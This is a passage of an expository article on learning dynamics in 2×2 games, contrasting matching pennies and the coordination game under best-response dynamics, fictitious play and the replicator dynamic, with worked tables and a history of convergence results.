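# Matching pennies and the coordination game as models of cycling and settling in learning dynamics

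## The two games and the arrows between their outcomes

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its basic object, the normal-form game, consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a table of the payoffs for every combination of strategies. Much of the theory concerns equilibria, which are combinations in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Research on learning dynamics examines what happens when players who are not yet at an equilibrium play the same game repeatedly and adjust their choices according to a rule. Play settles at an equilibrium with some games and rules, and cycles with others.

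Matching pennies is the textbook example of cycling, and the coordination game is the textbook example of settling. Both are 2×2 games, with two players who each have two strategies. In matching pennies, as Baez describes it in *Game Theory (Part 13)*, each player secretly turns a penny to heads or tails, and then both reveal their coins. If the coins match, one player keeps both pennies; if they differ, the other player does. In the coordination game, both players want to make the same choice, like two drivers who meet on a road where no law fixes the side to drive on.

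One player, Row, chooses a row of the table, and the other, Column, chooses a column. In each cell the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| Matching pennies | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

| Coordination game | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Row: tails | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

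Row's payoffs are the same in both tables, and Column's differ only in sign. In matching pennies, the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum. In the coordination game, the two players' payoffs are equal in every cell.

A strategy profile is one choice of strategy for each player, or one cell of the table. The four profiles here are HH, HT, TH and TT, with Row's choice first. A player's best response to an opponent's choice is the strategy with the highest payoff against it. Row's best response is to match in both games. Column's best response is to match in the coordination game and to mismatch in matching pennies.

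A profile is a pure Nash equilibrium if each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. The coordination game has two, HH and TT. Matching pennies has none, because in every profile one player loses a penny and would have won one by turning the coin over. It does have an equilibrium if players may randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategies, and a mixed Nash equilibrium is a pair of such distributions where neither player can raise their expected payoff by changing their own. In the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads with probability one half. Baez checks this by calculating that, against a fair coin, heads earns Row ½·1 + ½·(−1) = 0 and tails earns the same, so Row can't do better than zero. The same calculation works for Column.

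### Drawing the arrows

The four profiles are the corners of a square. Row changes strategy along the vertical sides, and Column changes strategy along the horizontal sides. An arrow on each side points to the profile preferred by the player who changes strategy along it.

In matching pennies, the coins match at HH and Column loses. Column can go from −1 to 1 by switching to tails, so an arrow runs from HH to HT. At HT the coins differ and Row loses, so Row switches to tails and an arrow runs from HT to TT. The coins match again at TT, so Column switches back to heads and an arrow runs from TT to TH. At TH Row switches back to heads, which returns the pair to HH and completes a closed loop of four arrows.

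Row's payoffs are the same in the coordination game, so the two vertical arrows are still HT to TT and TH to HH. Column now prefers a match and would switch to heads from HT and to tails from TH, which adds arrows from HT to HH and from TH to TT.

```
 Matching pennies        Coordination game

   HH  →  HT               HH  ←  HT
   ↑       ↓               ↑       ↓
   TH  ←  TT               TH  →  TT
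```

No arrow joins opposite corners such as HH and TT, because both players would have to change at once to move between them.

This drawing is the preference graph of a game. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, define it for any number of players and strategies. Its nodes are the profiles, and an arrow joins two profiles that differ in one player's strategy, pointing to the one where that player's payoff is higher. It is also called the response graph, better-response graph or game graph, among other names. The graph keeps the order of a player's payoffs but not their size, so raising the stake in matching pennies from one penny to a thousand pounds would not change it. Conventions for ties vary. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, draw an arrow for every change that does not lower the mover's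 payoff, so two equal payoffs produce arrows both ways. Neither of the two games here has a tie, and an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can remove ties from any game.

A profile with no arrow leading out is a sink. When there are no ties, the sinks are exactly the pure Nash equilibria, and all of them are strict, meaning that a player who alone changes strategy ends up worse off. The coordination game has two sinks, HH and TT, and two sources, HT and TH, which have no arrows leading in. Matching pennies has neither sinks nor sources. Biggar and Shames, like several others before them, therefore use a broader notion. A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles, each reachable from every other along arrows, with no arrow leading out of the set. In the coordination game, HH and TT are each a sink equilibrium. In matching pennies, all four profiles together form a single sink equilibrium.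 Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium, even if it has no pure Nash equilibrium.

The best-response graph keeps only the arrows of the preference graph that lead to a player's best reply. With two strategies, a better reply is also the best one, so the two graphs coincide in 2×2 games. They can differ once one player has a third strategy. Biggar and Shames give a 2×3 zero-sum game in which following the arrows of the preference graph can lead from any profile to any other, while play that follows only best replies eventually stays within four of the six profiles.

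### Taking turns and moving together

The graph shows which moves the players would like to make but not who moves when, so a learning rule has to specify that. Best-response dynamics is the oldest and simplest rule. A player plays the best response to the opponent's last move, without considering earlier moves or what comes next.

Suppose first that the players take turns, with Row moving first, and that both games start from HT. In matching pennies, Row switches to tails to match Column (TT), Column switches to heads to avoid matching (TH), Row switches to heads (HH), and Column switches to tails (HT). The players are then back where they started, and the cycle repeats. Each move raises the mover's payoff from −1 to 1 and lowers the other player's from 1 to −1, so each player averages zero over a full cycle. In the coordination game, Row switches to tails (TT), and play stops there because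 Column already matches and has no reason to switch.

If Column had moved first in the coordination game, play would have stopped at HH instead. From either mismatched profile, play can reach either equilibrium, depending only on who moves first. In matching pennies, the order of play does not affect the path. Exactly one player wants to move at each profile, so if the other player gets the turn, nothing changes, and the next change continues round the square in the same direction. If a fair coin chooses who may move at each step, half the draws on average pick the player who does not want to move. A circuit then takes an average of eight draws instead of four, but the cycling never stops.

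Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, show that the order in which players move can determine whether play settles when a game's best-response graph contains cycles. If the graph has no cycles, as in the coordination game, play reaches a sink under any order that keeps giving each player a turn. In one three-player game with cycles and a single pure equilibrium, players who move in a fixed rotation cycle forever through four profiles, while players who move in random order eventually reach the equilibrium. As games with three or more players grow, the share of all games in which the fixed rotation reaches a pure equilibrium shrinks to zero, while the random order reaches one in almost all games that have one. With only two players, both orders are equally likely to reach a pure equilibrium.

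*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2017) gives a 4×4 game with both a loop of four profiles, like the one in matching pennies, and a pure equilibrium. From one starting profile, play enters the loop if Row moves first and reaches the equilibrium in one step if Column moves first.

The players can instead move simultaneously, each responding to what the other did in the previous round. The table shows the two timings side by side, from the same start.

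| Step | Matching pennies, taking turns | Matching pennies, moving together | Coordination, taking turns | Coordination, moving together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | HT | HT | HT | HT |
| 1 | TT | TT | TT | TH |
| 2 | TH | TH | TT | HT |
| 3 | HH | HH | TT | TH |
| 4 | HT | HT | TT | HT |

In matching pennies, it makes no difference whether the players move in turn or simultaneously, because at each outcome only one player wants to switch. In the coordination game, it matters when the players start mismatched. If both move simultaneously from HT, Row switches to tails to match Column while Column switches to heads to match Row. This takes them to TH, and the next round takes them back to HT. Both earn −1 in every round, less than the average of zero they would get by tossing coins, although each plays the best reply to the other's previous move. From a matched start, neither player switches.

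Under simultaneous best response, Row's choice in round 2 responds to Column's choice in round 1, which responded to Row's choice in round 0. Column's choice in round 2 likewise traces back to Column's choice in round 0. Play therefore consists of two independent sequences, in each of which the players take turns. In the coordination game starting from HT, the sequence that begins with Row's heads stays at heads, and the one that begins with Column's tails stays at tails. Each sequence has settled, but the profile in any round takes one coin from each, so the coins never match.

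The same kind of swap as between HT and TH occurs in larger games. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, studied games drawn at random from a class in which one function of the profile records every player's gain or loss from changing strategy alone. Turn-taking always ends at an equilibrium in this class. For two players with many strategies each, they prove that simultaneous play almost always ends in a swap between two profiles (a, b) and (a′, b′), where (a, b′) and (a′, b) are both equilibria. Given enough strategies, play enters the swap within about ten rounds with probability 95%. In their simulations with three or more players, simultaneous play instead reaches an equilibrium with a probability that approaches one as the number of strategies grows.

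Whether the coordination game settles depends on the rule as well as the game, and under one natural rule it doesn't settle from half the starting points.

### All sixteen squares

The graphs of matching pennies and the coordination game are two of the 16 possible for a 2×2 game without ties, since each of the square's four sides can carry its arrow in either direction. Row's two arrows give a rule for replying to Column, and there are four such rules: match, mismatch, always heads and always tails. Column has the same four. Each cell below pairs a rule for Row with a rule for Column and gives the type of graph and its sinks.

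| Row's rule | Column: match | Column: mismatch | Column: always heads | Column: always tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | coordination (HH, TT) | matching pennies (no sink) | one dominated strategy (HH) | one dominated strategy (TT) |
| Mismatch | matching pennies (no sink) | coordination (HT, TH) | one dominated strategy (TH) | one dominated strategy (HT) |
| Always heads | one dominated strategy (HH) | one dominated strategy (HT) | two dominated strategies (HH) | two dominated strategies (HT) |
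| Always tails | one dominated strategy (TT) | one dominated strategy (TH) | two dominated strategies (TH) | two dominated strategies (TT) |

Two of the sixteen graphs are matching pennies, one for each direction round the square, and two are coordination. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, call the coordination graph with sinks at HT and TH anticoordination. Chicken, in which each driver wants to be the one who does not swerve, is an anticoordination game. Swapping the names of Column's two strategies turns one coordination graph into the other, so they count as the same graph. Of the remaining twelve, eight have a dominated strategy for only one player and four have one for each player.

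A strategy is dominated if some other strategy of the same player gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. In the graph, this means that both of the player's arrows point the same way. A sensible player never uses a dominated strategy, so an opponent who knows this can delete it from the table and check whether any remaining strategy is now dominated. For example, in the game where Row prefers to match and Column always prefers heads, Column's tails is dominated and is deleted. Row's tails then gives a lower payoff than heads, so it is deleted too, and only HH remains. A game that shrinks to a single profile like this is dominance-solvable, and the remaining profile is its only Nash equilibrium. All twelve graphs with a dominated strategy are dominance-solvable. When each player has a dominated strategy, both can be deleted at once, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player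 does better by defecting whatever the other does.

In these twelve cases, best responses settle whatever the timing of moves. If only one player has a dominated strategy, simultaneous play settles in at most two rounds, because that player drops the strategy in the first and the other replies in the second. If both players have one, a single round is enough. Matching pennies and coordination are therefore the only 2×2 graphs in which best responses can fail to settle.

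The Prisoner's Dilemma also illustrates a limit of the graph, which shows where self-interested adjustment leads but not whether the players will like the outcome. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) gives a version in which both players get −5 at the sink, where both defect, but would get −2 if both cooperated. No arrow joins these two outcomes, because they sit at opposite corners and neither player can move between them alone.

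Other classifications of the 2×2 games keep more information. Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer published the best known in 1966, as Marris and colleagues recount. It ranks each player's four payoffs from worst to best, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 combinations, and merges those that differ only in the names of strategies or players, which leaves 78 games. Each of the sixteen arrow patterns covers 36 of the 576 rankings, because the arrows leave out comparisons that no player can act on, such as whether Row would rather win with heads or with tails. Peter Borm's 1987 classification uses only best responses and allows for ties, which gives fifteen classes. Without ties there are four, which Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The graph structure of two-player games*, name Matching Pennies, Coordination, Single-dominance and Double-dominance.

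If all eight payoffs are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the sixteen patterns are equally likely. Matching pennies and coordination then each turn up one time in eight, and the remaining three quarters of games are dominance-solvable. In the random games of Pangallo and colleagues, coordination graphs became more common when the two players' payoffs were positively correlated, and cycles became more common when they were negatively correlated.

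### Reversing one player's arrows

The two squares have the same vertical arrows, which belong to Row, but both of Column's horizontal arrows are reversed. Changing the sign of all Column's payoffs in matching pennies reverses all of Column's preferences, so the mismatcher becomes a matcher and the table becomes that of the coordination game. Changing the signs again restores matching pennies. Biggar and Shames call this operation reflection and extend the relation to two-player games of any size. Changing the sign of Row's payoffs instead also turns matching pennies into a coordination game, but in its anticoordination version, with sinks at HT and TH.

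In the table of sixteen games, reflecting Column swaps "match" with "mismatch" and "always heads" with "always tails". The number of dominated strategies in a game therefore stays the same, though the sink may move. Matching pennies and coordination are the only types that reflection turns into each other.

Matching pennies and the coordination game share a Nash equilibrium in which each player plays heads with probability one half. Let p be the probability that Row plays heads and q the probability that Column does. In both games, Row's expected payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, so the advantage of heads over tails is 4q − 2. For Column, this advantage is 4p − 2 in the coordination game and 2 − 4p in matching pennies. A player who mixes in equilibrium must be indifferent between heads and tails, so both players' advantages must be zero, which happens in either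 game only when p = q = ½. Each player's expected payoff at this point is zero.

Both games have a mixed equilibrium in which each player plays heads half the time. This is the only equilibrium of matching pennies, while the coordination game also has HH and TT. The mixed equilibrium alone does not distinguish the two games, but the players' incentives near it do. Suppose Row drifts to playing heads 60% of the time. In the coordination game, heads is now worth 0.4 more than tails to Column, so Column leans towards heads, which gives Row a reason to lean further towards heads. In matching pennies, heads is worth 0.4 less than tails to Column, so Column leans towards tails, which gives Row a reason to move back towards tails and past one half.

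## Fictitious play in the two games, from 1949

In fictitious play, each player responds to the opponent's whole record, whereas in best-response dynamics each responds only to the last move. A player in fictitious play counts how often the opponent has chosen each strategy, treats those frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and plays a best response to it. Both players then add the new choices to their counts and repeat the process.

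George Brown of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, devised the rule as a method for solving large zero-sum games. In *Notes on the Solution of Linear Systems Involving Inequalities*, Brown (1949) described two statisticians who know no game theory and always pick the strategy that would have done best against the opponent's plays so far. The number of operations per step is proportional to the length of the payoff table's sides, whereas the work in earlier methods grew faster. Staff at Harvard's computation laboratory estimated that their Mark III machine could do 1,000 steps on a 40×40 game in under an hour.

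Game theorists soon saw the rule as an explanation of equilibrium as well. The definition of a Nash equilibrium gives no reason why players would reach one. Fictitious play provides one, and players only have to track how often their opponent has used each strategy and play a best response. If their frequencies converge, the limit must be an equilibrium, because any strategy a player keeps using must be a best response to the frequencies the opponent is approaching. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, quote the textbook writers Luce and Raiffa, who found it plausible that repeated play would tend to a statistical equilibrium. For a time there was a conjecture that this happens in every game.

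"Converge" here refers to the time average, the share of rounds so far in which a player has used each strategy. The last iterate, the strategies in use in the current round, behaves quite differently in both 2×2 games.

### Matching pennies by hand

Players need some belief before the first round. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Learning in Repeated Games*, let the counts start from values other than zero, using matching pennies as their example. Suppose Row, the matcher, starts with a weight of 1.5 on Column's heads and 2 on Column's tails. Column, the mismatcher, starts with 2 on Row's heads and 1.5 on Row's tails. Each round adds 1 to the weight of the side the opponent showed. Since each player's starting weights differ by a half, they can never become equal.

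| Round | Row's weights on Column (heads, tails) | Column's weights on Row (heads, tails) | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 2 | 2, 1.5 | TT |
| 2 | 1.5, 3 | 2, 2.5 | TH |
| 3 | 2.5, 3 | 2, 3.5 | TH |
| 4 | 3.5, 3 | 2, 4.5 | HH |
| 5 | 4.5, 3 | 3, 4.5 | HH |
| 6 | 5.5, 3 | 4, 4.5 | HH |
| 7 | 6.5, 3 | 5, 4.5 | HT |
| 8 | 6.5, 4 | 6, 4.5 | HT |
| 9 | 6.5, 5 | 7, 4.5 | HT |
| 10 | 6.5, 6 | 8, 4.5 | HT |
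| 11 | 6.5, 7 | 9, 4.5 | TT |

Play goes round the square in the direction of the arrows, but it no longer moves on every round. It stays at TT for one round, TH for two, HH for three, HT for four and then TT for five, with the nth stay lasting n rounds. Each stay is longer because it has to undo the lead built up during the previous one. By the end of the three rounds at HH, for instance, Row's weight on Column's heads is 3.5 ahead of the weight on tails. Column then switches to tails, and Row needs four rounds of tails before switching too.

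The last iterate therefore circles forever, more and more slowly, but the averages settle. Row's share of heads is 70% after round 10, 33% after round 21, 61% after round 36, 40% after round 55, and 51% after round 5,050, the end of the hundredth stay. The swings shrink because the nth stay adds only n rounds to a record of about n²/2. Payoffs even out for the same reason. Row wins one round, loses two, wins three, loses four, and so on, so the running total grows much more slowly than the number of rounds.

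### The coordination game by hand

In the coordination game, both players want to match. Row starts with weights of 1 on Column's heads and √2 (about 1.41) on Column's tails, and Column starts with √2 on Row's heads and 1 on Row's tails.

| Round | Row's weights on Column (heads, tails) | Column's weights on Row (heads, tails) | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1.41 | 1.41, 1 | TH |
| 2 | 2, 1.41 | 1.41, 2 | HT |
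| 3 | 2, 2.41 | 2.41, 2 | TH |
| 4 | 3, 2.41 | 2.41, 3 | HT |

Row expects tails and Column expects heads, so each shows the side they expect and the coins don't match. Each then has slightly more evidence for the other side, so both switch and fail to match again, and this repeats forever. Each player shows heads in exactly half of any even number of rounds, so the averages approach the mixed equilibrium, but both players lose every round, as they did when each replied only to the other's last move. Each player tracks how often the opponent has shown each side, but not in what order, so neither can detect that the opponent always shows the opposite of their own coin.

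Other starting weights lead to a pure equilibrium. If both players start with more weight on heads, they play HH in the first round, and each round adds to those weights, so they stay there. If Row starts with 3 on tails instead of √2, the players fail to match in the first round, then Column switches to tails while Row stays, and play remains at TT.

A short calculation shows which starts settle. Suppose Row initially expects tails and Column expects heads, and let a player's lead be the difference between that player's two weights. Each round in which the coins don't match cuts both leads by one. If the leads have the same whole-number part, such as 2.3 and 2.6, they run out in the same round, both players switch together, and the coins never match. If the whole-number parts differ, the player with the smaller lead switches first and the coins match from then on. The starts that never match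 fill whole regions, so changing a starting weight slightly usually doesn't make play settle.

Whether this counts as success depends on the standard used to judge a learning rule. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* credits Fudenberg and Kreps with showing, in 1993, that convergence of beliefs is the wrong test for coordination games. In *Learning Mixed Equilibria* (1992), they had already used John Harsanyi's perturbed games to redefine convergence to a mixed equilibrium. In these games, small private variations in the payoffs make players' choices look random to each other.

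### Brown's own version

In the runs above, both players choose at once, as in most of the literature. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown made the players take turns, so that Column's choice in each round takes account of Row's choice in that round. Brown did this to simplify the calculation, and the detail was later forgotten.

Letting Column reply to Row's move within the same round changes play in both games. In the coordination game with the same weights, Row opens with tails, Column's weight on tails rises from 1 to 2, and Column replies with tails. The coins match in round 1 and in every later round. In matching pennies, Row opens with tails and Column replies with heads, then Row switches to heads and Column to tails. After these two rounds, each player's two weights have risen by the same amount. Neither side of the coin builds up a lead, so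 the runs of repeated moves never lengthen. The averages are exactly one half after every second round, but Row, who always moves first, loses every round.

Berger's paper also explains why fictitious play follows the arrows, using an "improvement principle" that it credits to Monderer and Sela. Suppose Row played heads in one round and tails in the next. The only new entry in Row's record is Column's latest coin. Heads was at least as good as tails before that entry and no better after it, so tails must be the better reply to that coin, and the switch follows an arrow. If both players switch in the same round, each switches to a better reply to a coin that the other has just abandoned, and play can jump between opposite corners of the square, as it does in the coordination game. This can't happen when the players take turns, as in Brown's version, and Berger uses that fact to prove that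 Brown's version always reaches a pure equilibrium in a large class of games that includes the coordination game.

### When the averages must converge

Julia Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that fictitious play solves every two-player zero-sum game, whether the players move together or in turn and however they break ties. Her proof compares the most Row could earn against Column's average play so far with the least Column could hold Row to against Row's average play. The first is never below the second, and the difference, now usually called the duality gap, is zero exactly when the averages form an equilibrium. Robinson showed that this gap always converges to zero.

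The proof is by induction on the size of the table. It tracks the accumulated gap, which is the gap multiplied by the number of rounds, over stretches of a fixed length. If some strategy was never a best reply during a stretch, play in that stretch was fictitious play on a smaller table without that strategy, so by the induction assumption the accumulated gap grew by only a tiny amount per round. If every strategy was a best reply at some point in the stretch, the running totals must still be close together, and the accumulated gap is below a bound that does not depend on the number of rounds played. In both cases the accumulated gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

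Koichi Miyasawa extended the result in 1961 to all games with two players and two strategies each, zero-sum or not. The theorem covers both matching pennies and the coordination game, and the endless misses qualify as convergence under it. It depends on a particular rule for breaking ties. In 1996 Monderer and Sela found a 2×2 game where, under a different rule, the averages never approach an equilibrium. Their game is degenerate, which means that some player gets the same payoff from two strategies against one of the opponent's strategies.

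An extreme case shows how ties can prevent convergence. Suppose Row wants to match and Column earns nothing whatever happens. Column is always indifferent, so it may play heads until heads make up 60% of its past plays, then tails until the share falls to 40%, and so on forever. Row's best reply flips each time the share passes one half. When Column's share of heads is 60%, an equilibrium would require Row to play only heads, but Row's record includes many tails from the previous swing. In nondegenerate 2×2 games, which include matching pennies and the coordination game, the averages converge under any tie-breaking rule.

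### Why four-cycles are special

Fictitious play converges in matching pennies even if the four arrows have different weights, for example because Row cares more about matching on heads than on tails. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) check this in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* by following one lap of the square. They let the players revise continuously instead of in rounds, and they track the total payoff each strategy would have earned so far.

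Let a be what Column gains by moving from HH to HT, b what Row gains from HT to TT, c what Column gains from TT to TH, and d what Row gains from TH to HH. We start when Row has just switched to heads and Column's total for heads exceeds its total for tails by x.

- At HH, Column's lead shrinks at rate a and is gone after a time x/a. Row's total for heads meanwhile pulls ahead by dx/a.
- At HT, Row's lead shrinks at rate b and is gone after dx/(ab). Column builds a lead of dx/b for tails.
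- At TT, Column's lead is gone after dx/(bc), while Row builds a lead of dx/c for tails.
- At TH, Row's lead is gone after x/c, and Column's total for heads has pulled ahead by x.

After a full lap the lead is x again, because each weight has multiplied it once and divided it once. Each lap therefore takes the same time, the leads stay bounded as play continues, and the averages converge to the equilibrium. When the game is played in rounds and both players move at once, each player notices a change slightly late, which is why the stays in the table above grow by one each time.

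Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström proved in 1998 that the cancellation occurs only in four-cycles. If continuous fictitious play in a two-player game follows a longer cycle from a whole region of starting points, the averages do not converge.

A game with such a cycle was by then more than thirty years old. Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, published it in 1964 and thereby ended the hope that fictitious play converges in every game. In its simplest numerical form, each player has three strategies:

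| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row: 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row: 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wants to match Column's number. Column wants to be one step ahead of Row on the loop from 1 to 3 to 2 and back to 1. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time. If both players start at 1, fictitious play cycles through six profiles: (1,1), (1,3), (3,3), (3,2), (2,2) and (2,1). In the other three profiles neither player earns anything, so the game is not zero-sum. Shapley thought fictitious play could fail only in games that mix competition with coordination.

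Here too each stay is longer than the last, but it grows by a factor instead of by one round. In this example the factor settles at about 1.466, the solution of θ³ − θ² = 1, so a full lap takes almost ten times as long as the one before. The latest stay always makes up about a third of the whole record, so it keeps moving the averages. In matching pennies the latest stay's share of the record shrinks toward zero. Shapley's proof uses only the order of the payoffs, with strict inequalities in place of the zeros. For any payoffs in that order, the stays at any one profile grow at least exponentially from lap to lap.

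Biggar and Shames show that Shapley's game is the smallest two-player game that could behave this way. Without a sink, the graph must contain a cycle. The players alternate moves in a shortest cycle, because a single move could replace two in a row by the same player, so its length is even. A shortest cycle longer than four has length at least six, which requires three strategies per player. They prove that Shapley's graph is the only 3×3 graph with neither a sink nor a four-cycle. With three players, two strategies each are enough. In a game that James Jordan published in 1993, three people sit in a circle and each tries to mismatch the neighbour on the left. The averages in that game also end up on a six-cycle.

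In a two-player game where one player has two strategies, a shortest cycle can't be longer than four. Monderer and Sela (1997) proved that fictitious play converges in nondegenerate 2×3 games, and Berger (2003), in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*, extended the result to any number of strategies for the second player. From almost every start in these games, play ends either at a pure equilibrium or on a four-cycle.

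### How fast the averages converge

Brown guessed in 1949 that the error falls like 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, whatever the size of the payoff table. The hand-worked run of matching pennies converges more slowly. Its duality gap is twice the sum of the distances of Row's and Column's shares of heads from one half. The gap is 0.4 after 10 rounds, 0.22 after 36 and 0.02 after 5,050, or roughly 1.4/√t. Cutting it to 0.002 would take half a million rounds. With the same starting weights, the error does fall like 1/t when the players take turns. Robinson had noticed in numerical examples that taking turns seemed faster.

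In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, up to a constant, in every zero-sum game. Robinson's induction gives a rate of t^(−1/(m+n−2)) for a table with m rows and n columns. For a 10×10 game this is t^(−1/18), which is much slower than Karlin's rate. For a 2×2 game it is t^(−1/2), so Robinson's proof already establishes Karlin's rate for matching pennies.

Fictitious play can converge more slowly when the pennies have more than two sides. Adding one to each of the matcher's payoffs and halving the results makes a match worth 1 and a miss 0, without changing any best response. The matcher's table is then the 2×2 identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the n×n identity matrix is the same game played with n-sided coins. Daskalakis and Pan proved in 2014 that fictitious play on this matrix can be as slow as t^(−1/n), which is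 Karlin's rate for two sides and slower for three. In their three-sided run, Row repeats one side while Column's counts on the other two catch up. Both players then play two-sided pennies on those other sides until Row's counts are level again, and the gap from this inner game adds to the total each time.

Daskalakis and Pan's construction needs the players to break ties in whatever way most slows convergence at each step. They split the conjecture into a strong form, which allows any tie-breaking and which they had refuted, and a weak form, in which ties are broken by a fixed or random rule. In 2021 Jacob Abernethy, Kevin Lai and Andre Wibisono supported the weak form by proving the 1/√t rate for every matrix with positive entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. Under such a rule, matching pennies with any number of sides converges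 at the rate Karlin conjectured, even if a match on one side pays more than a match on another.

Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved the weak form with a 10×10 game in which fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/3) and no ties occur after the first round. Nine of the ten strategies form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the tenth is used only for an opening move that sets up the scores. Fictitious play on one copy alone would converge at a rate of 1/√t. In Wang's game, play stays in one copy for a while, then moves to the next and then to the third. The payoffs between copies wipe out the progress made in each, so play enters every copy as if starting afresh.

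In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (November 2026), Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono construct a zero-sum game for every whole number k ≥ 2 in which fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/k). Each game has (k+1)² − 5 strategies per player and again has no ties after the opening move. No single power of t therefore bounds the convergence rate for all zero-sum games. Halving the gap takes four times as many rounds in matching pennies and 256 times as many in their game with 76 strategies per player. They start from rock-paper-scissors and enlarge the game step by step. They developed the construction with ChatGPT and Gemini and checked it in the proof assistant Lean. They leave open which features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate, and whether n×n games without ties can be as slow as Robinson's bound allows.

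Fictitious play can converge faster with a different weighting rule. The ordinary version gives the new best response a weight of 1/t in the average. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead choose the weight at each step to minimize the duality gap, subject to a small minimum weight, and prove a 1/t convergence rate with a constant that depends on the game.

### A set of equilibria or a single point

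Robinson's theorem guarantees that the averages approach the set of equilibria. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so the averages converge to it. In a zero-sum game with many equilibria, they may keep moving within the set. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that they must do so, whatever the tie-breaking rule, when a player's equilibrium strategies fill a region, each of them uses every pure strategy, and the player's record starts outside that region.

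One of Moon's example games extends matching pennies. Row gets 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, but Column has a third option that gives Row 1/4 whatever Row does. This option is Column's best response when Row plays heads between 1/4 and 3/4 of the time, and every such mixture is an equilibrium strategy for Row.

Suppose Row is playing heads and the share of heads so far is one half. Column takes the fixed payment, which is worth the same to Row on heads as on tails, so Row has no reason to switch and keeps playing heads. Once the share passes three quarters, Column does better with tails, and plays tails until Row also does better with tails, given Column's past play. Row then switches to tails. When the share falls back below three quarters, Column returns to the fixed payment, and Row keeps playing tails until the share drops below one quarter. The share keeps moving back and forth between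 one quarter and three quarters, and each crossing roughly triples the number of rounds played so far.

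## The replicator dynamic in the two games, from 1978

In fictitious play, a player shows one side of the coin until the counts favour the other side, then switches completely. Under the replicator dynamic, each player's probability of playing heads changes gradually, rising while heads has a higher payoff than tails and falling while it has a lower one.

The rule comes from biology. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price defined an evolutionarily stable strategy, a mix of behaviours in a population that no small group of mutants can invade. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, added an account of how a population moves when it is not in such a state. They assumed that animals pass their strategy on to their offspring and that the number of animals using a strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff. If the users of one strategy multiply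 at 3% a year in a population that grows at 1%, their share of the population grows at 2% a year. In general, a strategy's share s changes at the rate

s′ = s × (payoff of the strategy − average payoff in the population),

where the prime stands for the rate of change over time. Taylor and Jonker noted that individuals who tend to switch to whatever is doing well would also make successful strategies more common, so the equation can describe learning as well as breeding.

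Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund gave the equation its name in 1983. Taylor and Jonker had modelled a single population whose members play against each other, but matching pennies has two roles and needs a population for each. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, credits the two-population version to Schuster, Sigmund and their co-authors, who applied it to Richard Dawkins's battle of the sexes. In that game males are faithful or philandering, females are coy or fast, and the arrows form a loop like the one in matching pennies. The shares in the two populations can equally well represent the mixed strategies of two individual players, and this section uses that interpretation.

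### The equations

Let x be the probability that Row plays heads and y the probability that Column does. With two strategies, the payoff of heads minus the average payoff is (1−x) times the advantage of heads over tails. That advantage, as calculated earlier for the mixed equilibrium, is 4y − 2 for Row in both games, and for Column 2 − 4x in matching pennies and 4x − 2 in the coordination game. The equations are therefore:

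- Matching pennies: x′ = x(1−x)(4y−2) and y′ = −y(1−y)(4x−2)
- Coordination game: x′ = x(1−x)(4y−2) and y′ = y(1−y)(4x−2)

The state of play is a point in a square whose corners are the four profiles. On a side of the square, one player is certain of their choice and only the other player's probability changes, so the point follows the arrow of the preference graph. The factors x(1−x) and y(1−y) slow each player's change as they approach certainty, and a player who gives heads a probability of zero never starts playing it. In both games, play stands still at the four corners and at the centre, where both probabilities are one half. Papadimitriou and Piliouras point out in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game* that the two games share these five rest points but behave quite differently everywhere else.

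### Closed orbits in matching pennies

The product x(1−x) measures how mixed Row's play is. It is ¼ when Row tosses a fair coin and zero when Row is certain. Its logarithm changes at the rate

(1−2x)(4y−2) = −2(2x−1)(2y−1),

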